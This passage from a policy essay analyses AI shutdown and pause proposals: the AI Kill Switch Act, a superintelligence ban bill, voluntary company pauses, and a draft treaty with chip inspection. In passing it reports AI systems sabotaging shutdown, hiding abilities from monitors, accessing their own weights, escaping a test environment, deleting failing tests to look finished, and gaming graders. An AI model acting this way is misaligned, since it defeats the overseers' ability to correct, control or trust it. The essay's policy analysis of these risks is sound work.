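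An order can apply to one system, as when the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 for 20 months while other airliners kept flying. A pause stops a whole line of work for a time. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous, and it resumed funding them in December 2017 under new review rules. A permanent ban has no end date, although whoever made it can repeal it. The FAA banned civilian supersonic flight over the United States in 1973, and the ban was still in force when President Trump told the agency to repeal it in 2025.

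### An order to shut down one system

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July. The bill would give an emergency power to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but does not need their agreement. After finding that a "covered incident" has occurred, the secretary may order the company involved to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which can mean cutting off users, stopping the model from running or shutting it down.

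The Act covers systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. If a data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H100 rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. The Act applies to companies that offer such a system through a hosted service and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If the revenue test applied to each model separately, it would exempt a new model in its first months, which the sponsors presumably did not intend. A company that only publishes weights seems to fall outside the Act, and shutting down its servers would achieve little anyway. The secretary must update both definitions by rule every year.

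Four kinds of event count as a covered incident if they happen outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
- It hides an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
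- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include changing its own safety restrictions and getting at its own weights without permission.

The last item is very broad. AI systems routinely pursue goals that nobody intended, as when a coding assistant deletes a failing test so that its work appears finished. On a literal reading, the secretary could find a covered incident at nearly any large AI company in nearly any week. The only real limit on the order would then be the word "proportionate", and the company would have to persuade somebody that the order was disproportionate.

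The Act also requires companies to be able to suspend any user account that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of an incident, or merely of a breach of the law or the company's terms of service. An emergency order may require such suspensions. The company must notify users whom an order might affect, where it can, and it can appeal the order, but the bill gives users no right to appeal.

Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and nobody would go to prison. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, disobeying an order for a year could cost $7.3 billion, so few would try it.

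Under the Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the secretary who issued an order to reconsider it, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. American aviation law has almost the same timetable for emergency orders that suspend a pilot's or an airline's certificate, with 48 hours to object and five days for a decision. But those objections go to the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the FAA, the agency that issues the orders. If the board finds no emergency, the order stops.

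A court could suspend an order while it considered the case, but the D.C. Circuit declined to do that for the Pentagon's label on Anthropic and then took 200 days to rule. If a model loses half its commercial value every six months, it would lose about 53 per cent of that value before a company won a case that took 200 days. An order under the Act has no expiry date. The secretary must report to Congress on each order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

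This is still much better than the June letter. The triggers would be in a public statute, Congress would learn what the government had ordered and why, and a judge could rule on the order. A few changes would answer most of the objections: a narrower fourth trigger, an expiry after perhaps 30 days unless a court granted an extension, and an independent body to hear the first appeal.

The bill would do slightly less than its supporters claim. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office presents it as a remedy for two events, the escape of an OpenAI model from its test environment and the June order against Anthropic. The escape began during a test, and the bill's definition of a covered incident excludes structured testing, although a lawyer could argue that a model loose on another company's servers is no longer in a test. Commerce issued the June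 order because somebody had found a way around a model's safeguards. Nobody had died, and the model was not pursuing a purpose of its own, so this probably would not have been a covered incident. An administration could still go back to export law, which the bill does not change.

There is also a security argument against kill switches, which is that an enemy could use them. In 2004 and 2005 intruders used the wiretapping software in Vodafone's Greek exchanges to spy on the prime minister and about a hundred other people. In 2024 Chinese hackers inside American phone networks copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. The more hospitals, banks and army units depend on a few AI models, the more an enemy would gain by switching one off. An enemy might do this by provoking an incident that leads the government to shut the model down.

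This objection applies less to the Kill Switch Act than to some other designs, because the bill gives the government no switch of its own. The company keeps the controls and carries out the order, and every company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off, as Anthropic did within hours in June. The objection is much stronger against Plan A, where software in the chips would let either of two governments stop them directly. An order under the bill could still cause a sudden loss of service. When the secretary writes the general rules, he must consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the possibility of moving users to an earlier version of the model, but the bill does not repeat that duty for emergency orders, where it would matter most.

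Safety groups supported the bill. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. That finding is not surprising, since the question included no drawbacks. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network made a commercial argument that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that companies able to stop their AI agents will win customers in riskier markets. If that were fully true, companies would develop this ability without a law.

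### A ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill to ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill covers any system that outperforms people at mental work across most fields or tasks, or that is able to destroy humanity, or strip it of power, by a plan of its own. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, went further by including systems that merely match human performance across "a broad range" of domains, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

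Even the narrower definition leaves open whether the humans in question are average adults or the best specialists, and whether a task means answering a written question or running a laboratory. Depending on those choices, the ban could cover nothing that exists or chatbots that people use every day. Marcus, responding to the first announcement, called the proposal naive about the difficulty of measuring such things and warned that it would "leave room for authoritarians to play games with the rules". In 2026 the government found powers in words that had looked much clearer than "most domains or tasks", which fits his warning.

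The bill also bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic," which it defines as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Deployment includes use inside a company. The bill lists six such traits, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the list also includes a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions.

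The words "possess" and "fund" extend the bill far beyond the big companies. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model that can write a working cyberattack possesses it. A university group that trains a small model to lie, to learn how to detect lying, has developed a system that deceives humans. An investor in either could be funding a banned system. A judge might read "could lead to" as excluding harmless cases, such as a poker program that bluffs, but people would have to take the risk before a judge had ruled.

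Reason bases its strongest objection on the sponsors' press release, which stated that current models can break into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both traits, so by the sponsors' account it would outlaw models that frontier companies are developing now. The magazine also objects that criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, people are usually reckless if they know of a serious risk and ignore it without good reason. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and engineers at frontier companies know that the next model may be better at hacking than the last. Under that standard, an engineer might commit the offence just by continuing to work.

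Sanders and Casar could accept most of this and reply that it is what they intend. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Their September summary also gives the new agency the job of supervising the removal of dangerous abilities such as unauthorised hacking, which suggests that they expected some existing models to be repaired rather than destroyed. But a company can hardly repair a model that it is forbidden to possess, and a summary published before the bill cannot protect anyone from a prosecutor who relies on the statute. Reason is right about the text. Either the sponsors want to ban today's best models and the bill's title understates this, or the list of traits needs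 limits.

The penalties make that vagueness serious. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years in some cases, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means being forced to dissolve. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But a model's capacity to deceive is harder to establish than the weight of a quantity of plutonium, and honest experts can disagree about it.

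Besides the ban, the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about twice that. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing anything to the public. A board of experts would advise the department, which would also work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence abroad.

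The pause is formally temporary, but its length would depend on people who may want to prolong it or end it quickly. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013 because opponents of the bureau's design blocked any nominee. A president who disliked AI could extend the pause for years by leaving posts empty, while one who favored AI could fill them in a month and issue minimal rules. A fixed end date, with a vote required to extend it, would take that choice away from the president.

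The compute threshold would also let more capable models through over time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, after one year of the pause a company could stay just under 10^25 operations and still build what used to take 10^26. The list of banned traits is there partly to catch such models, so making it clearer and shorter would weaken the pause, a drawback the bill's critics tend not to mention.

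Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. One was Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who thinks that on the present course the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Brendan Steinhauser, a safety advocate whose Alliance for Secure AI supports the kill switch, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but withheld his endorsement and asked for a "more measured approach". Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

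In November, Casar told an interviewer that a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress and might win Republican votes. Its effects could still be large. The September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it, and AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies. Reason cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and that AI's own contribution to research explained most of the increase. A ban on AI that speeds up AI research would therefore require companies to stop something they do every day, and inspectors would have to monitor engineers' work closely to enforce it.

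### Who may lift a ban

Marcus supports an AI agency and could accept a pause of some years, but he objects to the bill because he thinks a permanent ban observed only by the United States would guarantee that the country falls behind. He prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute. It would let companies go on developing narrow tools and systems well below the frontier. They could build more capable, general and autonomous systems only after showing "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they could control them. Marcus likes this because it gives companies a standard to meet and therefore a reason to do the research.

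Judged by who decides, the ban is more democratic than Aguirre's version, contrary to what their reputations suggest. Elected legislators impose the ban and only they can undo it, so it is hardly technocratic. Aguirre's version is more flexible, but it gives the most important decision to an expert authority, and the "high assurance" standard leaves that authority a great deal of discretion. Anyone who objects to both rigid bans and expert agencies has to explain who should decide instead, and many libertarians would say the company.

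A later Congress could repeal a permanent ban, but under current Senate rules it would usually need 60 of 100 senators to bring the repeal to a vote, and then the president's signature. Forty-one senators could therefore keep the ban in place after most of the country had changed its mind. If the law had to be renewed every five years, 41 senators could end it by blocking renewal. Given how uncertain everyone is about superintelligence, a ban that expires after a longer term seems better than either.

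### Whether a pause would protect the leaders or never end

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that a pause shields dominant firms. During a pause on training, companies that already have strong models can keep selling them, while a newcomer that needs a large training run to compete must wait. When the pause ends, the established companies also have the lawyers and safety staff to get approval first. This is a good objection to a pause that covers only training, and it gets stronger the longer the pause lasts.

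Cato's worry about established companies applies badly to the Sanders and Casar bill. The dominant firms own most of the models with the banned traits, and they would lose the right to possess those models. A small company whose model could neither hack nor speed up research would be better off than before. The worry does apply well to the charter system that follows the pause.

Other opponents fear that a pause would never end. Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research project AI Impacts, answers that the risk of never restarting is low. Past cases support both sides. In July 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues to put off some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the following February a conference at Asilomar in California agreed to resume most of them under safety rules. The pause on funding dangerous virus experiments ended too. But the ban on supersonic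 flight lasted half a century, and Italy, which closed its nuclear power stations after a referendum in 1987, voted in 2011 not to start again.

Grace is probably right about AI, because the pressure to restart would be enormous. Few passengers missed supersonic flights over land, whereas hundreds of millions of people use AI and some of the richest companies in the world sell it. Governments would also worry that a rival had restarted in secret. The ratchet, by which emergency powers outlast the emergency, is a reason for doubt, but a pause that officials kept in place despite that much commercial pressure would be an unusual case of it. In the Italian example, voters decided twice, and it is not obvious that a pause has gone wrong if the public keeps choosing to extend it.

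The acceptable risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on how likely a catastrophe is without one. Suppose that a future with safe advanced AI is worth 1, a catastrophe 0, and a world that never restarts AI development 0.5. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, and that a pause would halve it, values going ahead at 0.90. They value a pause at 0.95 if development later resumes and 0.5 if it does not, so they should prefer a pause unless the chance of never restarting is above about 11 per cent. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent, and also expects a pause to halve it, should reject a pause if the chance of never restarting is above about 1 per cent. Even if both agreed with Grace that the chance of never restarting is 5 per cent, they would still disagree about the pause. This calculation leaves out what people lose while they wait, which counts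 against a pause in both cases.

### Pauses that companies choose

If a law is too dangerous, companies could slow down voluntarily. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety with each other. Sam Altman also favoured a slower pace but said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. David Sacks, who accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, sees such appeals as a market leader asking for protection from its rivals.

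Six days later chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging, according to the Associated Press, that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The case looks weak on what has happened so far. American antitrust law punishes agreements, and several executives saying similar things in public is not enough to prove one. Competitors may also lobby together for a law that would restrict them all, a right the Supreme Court recognised in 1961 in a case about railways campaigning against lorries.

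An actual agreement to slow down would be much harder to defend in court, even if its motive were safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence, because Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public and a trade association could not decide otherwise. The companies can therefore ask the government to slow them all down with little legal risk, but they take a serious one if they arrange it among themselves. Amodei's request for a waiver was sensible, and Altman's reply holds only for work that each company does alone.

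OpenAI acted alone when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It set the trigger, the scope and the end date itself. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, wants a broader pause. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports his view that the companies should pause further progress in algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, Christiano argues, China could steal the most advanced system, and slowing down would then be too risky for the companies even if they saw their models going wrong. Christiano, who was speaking for himself, puts the chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three. His pause has a clear end condition, unlike the one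 in the Sanders and Casar bill, but the companies would still decide when they had met it.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight on average, its perplexity is about 8, and better models score lower. Perplexity takes little computing to measure, and companies can check each other's results on the same text.

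Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December by publishing the company's own figures and offering to work together, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, can make it much more capable without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity would push companies to use more of it. Since critics of safety training worry that reinforcement learning teaches models to game their graders, the limit might make models riskier at the same level of measured ability.

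Private limits are less coercive than a statute. Nobody goes to prison for breaking them, a company can leave the agreement, and a newcomer that never signed is not bound by it. As long as that is true, the agreement is hardly authoritarian towards the companies, but it is less accountable to everyone else than almost any law. Customers cannot vote Altman out, freedom-of-information requests do not cover the meetings where the limits change, and if all the strongest companies sign, a customer who objects has no equally good alternative. The public could contest the arrangement mainly through antitrust suits like the one in September, which is a reason to be wary of a broad waiver.

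The United States has tried giving private agreements the force of law. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, trade associations drafted codes for their own industries and the president approved them. The codes were exempt from antitrust law, and businesses that broke them could face criminal charges. Small firms complained that their larger competitors had written the rules. In 1935 the Supreme Court unanimously struck the system down in a case brought against Brooklyn poultry dealers. An antitrust waiver that let AI companies discuss safety, with published minutes and an end date, would not resemble that system. But if a waiver let them set limits that the government then enforced on everybody, those limits would be binding like a statute and agreed in secret like a cartel's.

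## World government and treaty enforcement

A law that slows only American companies may gain little time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team guessed that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, somebody elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. Safety advocates who want a long halt therefore want it to cover the whole world, and critics answer that only a world government could enforce one.

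### Treaties, agencies, world governments and singletons

A treaty is a set of promises between states, which usually enforce it at home and can usually leave it. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has no inspectors. An international agency employs its own staff to check whether states keep their promises. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors into nuclear plants, but it cannot arrest anyone or send troops. It can report cheating to the United Nations Security Council, where governments decide what to do. Neither MIRI's draft nor Plan A would create a world government, which could make laws, levy taxes and use force anywhere without any country's consent.

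Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can defeat any threat to its supremacy and control such things as taxes and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced on everyone else. Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, and that a good one could end arms races. He also writes that if a singleton goes bad, "a whole civilization goes bad". A singleton has no neighbours to which it could lose people, ideas or a war, as a badly run country might.

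A treaty organisation could acquire some of this power without being called a government. If its officials could shut down any data centre on Earth and nobody could overrule them, its legal status would offer little reassurance. It matters more whether a country can refuse, appeal or leave.

### What the strongest proposal would do

Researchers have been drafting AI treaties for some years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. MIRI's draft is much more detailed, with 15 articles and a commentary on each. Its main rules are these:

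- **Training.** Governments would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which is less than DeepSeek used for a model it released in 2024. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list.
- **Chips.** Within 120 days, members would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, and move it to a monitored site. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, mostly to run existing models. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.
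- **Research.** Members would restrict work on better general training methods, on training across scattered computers and on better AI chips. They could not fund, teach or publish anything on the prohibited list. Medical and other specialised uses of AI would stay legal.
- **Inspection.** American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, follow where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. If the treaty's council agreed, inspectors could demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours.
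- **Enforcement.** Sanctions would normally come first. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment of anyone trying to build superintelligence, including a country that never signed.

The council would initially have two members, the United States and China, and would act only when both agreed. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, which makes the treaty weaker in this respect than critics suppose. Each could still rely on its intelligence agencies and the inspectors already at registered sites, but it could not force its way into a suspicious building in the other country.

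A country such as Indonesia, by contrast, could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore them and adopt others without Indonesia's vote. To leave, Indonesia would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. It could still face attack afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. The treaty would have no end date. For every country except the United States and China, this arrangement fits the ordinary meaning of authoritarian power fairly well, because they could hardly contest or escape it. Adding more states to the council, which the draft allows, would help.

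MIRI's team admits that governments could misuse the chip monitoring and the tracking of researchers, but argues that the present course is far more dangerous. It says that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unprecedented power. This is consistent with MIRI's doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence soon, because it also warns that a builder who lost control might kill everyone. People who don't expect superintelligence have no reason to accept either warning.

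### What inspectors could see

Checking a limit on training need not mean reading everyone's data. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a less intrusive system, named after one of DeepMind's language models. It would work in three steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each data-centre chip copies the part of the model in the chip's memory. It stores a short fingerprint of the copy, from which nobody can reconstruct the model.
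2. The company keeps a record of every training run, including the data and settings. Training on the same data with the same settings gives nearly the same model, so inspectors can test whether the record really leads to the fingerprinted copy. Shavit hoped that they could do this without seeing the data, though parts of the method were still unsolved.
3. Governments track chips from the factory onward, and inspectors check a random sample for tampering. A company that does not want foreigners in its data centre can send the chips to a neutral site.

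Inspectors would need to find evidence on only one of the chips a company used to break the rules. Shavit calculated that about 232 inspectors could catch a training run of 10^25 operations with 90 per cent probability within 30 days of its end, if the world had ten million fast chips and each inspector checked 1,000 a year. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

Lower limits require many more inspectors. With 20 million chips as fast as an H100, Shavit's formula gives about 1,500 inspectors for a limit of 10^24. For the draft treaty's lower threshold of 10^22, inspectors would have to check every chip more than seven times a year. Random sampling therefore cannot do everything MIRI's team wants, which helps explain why its draft relies on resident inspectors and cameras.

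Engineers have made more progress on locating chips than on monitoring their use. A trusted computer can send a chip a message that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The act would make the Commerce Department require location checks on exported AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that devices for counting a chip's operations still lack working prototypes. MIRI's team expected reliable built-in controls to take two to five years.

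Hidden clusters are the biggest gap in treaty enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight treaty proposals and concluded that finding unregistered chips would be the first task to become impossible as dangerous training needed less hardware. They work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that warns about such risks, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Researchers using public sources, who looked only for large sites, had located only 15 per cent of the world's leading AI chips. Hundreds of thousands of chips, perhaps millions, have no known owner.

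These figures pose a problem for MIRI's draft, which would require registration above 16 chips. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 1,000 hidden H100s could pass the treaty's 10^24 limit in about a month. Governments would have to find clusters of that size from sales records, informers and police work. The job would get easier once they had found the existing chips, because only a few companies can make new ones.

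Inspections would have other gaps too. A user might disguise forbidden training as permitted work, much as people trick chatbots into ignoring their rules, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that training spread across thousands of consumer devices would defeat checks that focus on AI chips. Shavit's system also does not cover home computers or small models, and it cannot stop anyone from copying a finished model. He saw some of these gaps as a protection, because an authoritarian government could not use the system to police small-scale work. Enforcing rules on personal computers, he wrote, would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

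### Watching researchers

Critics who call compute control a dystopian surveillance apparatus often object to the people in charge as much as to the monitoring. The blogger thedavidsj argues in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* that whoever ran a worldwide regime over computing would necessarily hold great power, because the controls would be severe and computing is so important. Supporters can fairly answer that inspectors who count chips in a warehouse learn little about anybody's private life, though that answer doesn't cover the monitoring of research.

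Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, supports restraint but takes the problem of enforcing it seriously in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). Researchers can improve algorithms without conspicuous buildings, so a government that wanted to be highly confident that nobody anywhere was secretly doing so would need surveillance that he calls "extremely scary", and much scarier than monitoring chips. He expects a serious government to enforce restrictions well enough at home, as governments already do with research on chemical weapons, but checking on a rival's scientists is far harder.

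MIRI's team thinks enforcement is possible because few people do the work. It estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Interviewing 5,000 people would be far less intrusive than Bostrom's panopticon. But the team also estimates that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. It acknowledged that its draft treaty was easier to enforce because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. Current models do a growing share of the leading companies' research, so a treaty signed now would probably have to monitor what people ask existing models to do. That would be much closer to reading their correspondence.

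### Bombing a data centre

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the most notorious enforcement proposal in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a March 2023 essay in Time. He wanted governments to shut down all large computing clusters, cap the compute used in training and lower the cap as algorithms improved, with no exception for militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if needed to prevent large training runs.

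The press treated this as a call for war. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky feared a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his remedy might cause. The headline is harsh but close to accurate, because he did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, but he did not propose using nuclear weapons. In an addendum soon afterwards, he cited George Orwell and Robert Heinlein to argue that writers should admit that politics rests on force. Laws are enforced with prison, and enforcing a treaty may require sanctions or a shooting war. He was defending force by states under a public agreement, not violence by individuals.

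A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* complained that Yudkowsky would attack countries whether or not they had signed the agreement. The description is accurate, and MIRI's draft treaty adopts the same rule. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares kept the threat of force and suggested monitoring anyone with more than eight of the best chips of 2024, half the number in the draft treaty.

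The reasoning is sound if a superintelligence built anywhere would kill people everywhere. A cluster in one country would then threaten all the others, and a clear threat to destroy it might deter the builder. How dangerous the cluster must be to justify a strike depends on the risk of the strike itself. If bombing it carried a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear war that killed half of humanity, the strike would kill 40 million people on average. It would save more lives than that only if the cluster had more than a 0.5 per cent chance of causing extinction. Few people who accept the premise would put the risk lower, but a government would have to judge a particular building from intelligence reports. Such judgements can be wrong, as when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

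The legal argument is weaker. MIRI's team relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not one. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike first even when an attack is imminent. The team cites sanctions on Iran and the 2025 bombing of its nuclear sites as precedents, but Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor is a less encouraging one. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack, and Iraq then began a larger secret weapons programme.

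To prevent abuse, the draft requires an attacker to publish its reasons, take no territory and stop when the danger has passed, and it requires the council to review every strike. But the council acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

Some analysts expect countries to restrain one another without a treaty, because each would threaten to sabotage a rival's dangerous project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, examines how this arrangement might become more stable. Carlsmith thinks such a regime looks dangerously unstable, partly because a country might learn to defend itself against sabotage.

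### A tyranny that never ends

The economist Bryan Caplan warned in a post for Econlib (2008) that people who want a world government to handle global risks could easily be preparing the way for something worse. In Caplan (2008), *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited, he guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would arise within a thousand years and last for a thousand more.

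Caplan reasons from how past tyrannies ended. Nazi Germany lost a war, but the Soviet Union and Maoist China softened from within after a dictator died and his successors lost their faith. In an earlier Econlib post (2005), he argued that foreign rivals make this more likely. A totalitarian state has to let future leaders see the outside world or fall dangerously behind, and what they see demoralises them. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign rivals, and if it also had technology for picking loyal successors, it might never end.

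Many people who worry about existential risk accept that a world government could be dangerous. *Singleton*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a stable tyrannical world government with mass surveillance as an existential risk in itself. *Stable totalitarianism*, a career guide for people who want to reduce such risks, also calls that outcome terrible but ranks it below the most urgent problems, because a regime would have to take several unlikely steps, including dominating much of the world and then entrenching itself.

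Caplan's estimates are a stronger argument against a world government than against a treaty. He thought the chance of global totalitarianism would rise to 25 per cent if the number of countries fell to one, and fall to 0.1 per cent if the number did not decrease at all. A chip treaty would not reduce the number of countries, but it could still weaken the protection that comes from rivalry between them, particularly if the United States and China ran it together and used AI to entrench themselves at home.

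The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people could not "vote with their feet" against a government that ruled everywhere. An AI treaty that every country joined would remove that choice on AI alone, since a researcher who objected could not move somewhere more permissive.

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir and once donated to MIRI, gives this fear a religious form. In four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, which reached the newspapers through leaked recordings, he described an Antichrist who gains power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising peace and safety. He suggested that in this century such a figure would want to stop science, and gave Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of the type. People who do not share his theology can still follow the political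 argument:

1. Talk of extinction makes people willing to accept controls they would otherwise refuse.
2. A global danger seems to require global controls.
3. Whoever runs global controls will end up ruling the world, and nobody will be able to leave.

History supports the first two steps better than the third. After Hiroshima, Albert Einstein and many other scientists said that only a world government could prevent a nuclear war. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own the world's dangerous nuclear facilities, with no veto to protect countries that broke the rules. The Soviet Union refused. Governments instead created the IAEA in 1957 and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. Even when they were terrified, rival states were unwilling to give up enough power to form a common government. Thiel could correctly reply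 that AI makes surveillance far cheaper than it was in 1946, but states are still rivals.

### Stopping everyone or approving the next step

Carlsmith sees a less obvious danger of centralised power, which depends on the difference between halting AI progress and approving further progress once it is safe. Within a country, a regulator can approve things without owning them, as the FAA certifies aircraft without building any. A company shows its safety evidence to officials, who keep its secrets from competitors, and the companies go on competing.

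This arrangement fails between enemies because no referee is neutral. An international body would need to know how an American system works to judge whether it is safe, and Washington would assume that any Chinese official on the staff would pass the secrets to Beijing. Leaked methods would also help secret projects that had escaped the treaty. Governments could solve this by sharing all their methods, but the leading country would lose its advantage. They could instead merge their work into one international project, or one country could approve its own systems and forbid everyone else's, but either option would put the strongest AI in few hands.

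A simple halt avoids the problem because nobody has to disclose new methods. That makes it easier for rivals to agree on, but it probably cannot last. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a cheater with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold fall each year, it would take one year. Progress would presumably slow during a halt, and Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could maintain one for at least a few years, but he doubts that it could for decades. When the halt ended, governments would have to decide how to approve new systems under pressure and without a procedure.

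MIRI's draft supports his worry. Its technical body would pass everything it learned to both Washington and Beijing, which is tolerable while companies may use only approved techniques and have few new secrets. But the draft suggests a globally monitored project to develop AI as one condition for lifting the ban. That project would need far stronger safeguards than the ban itself, and the draft describes hardly any.

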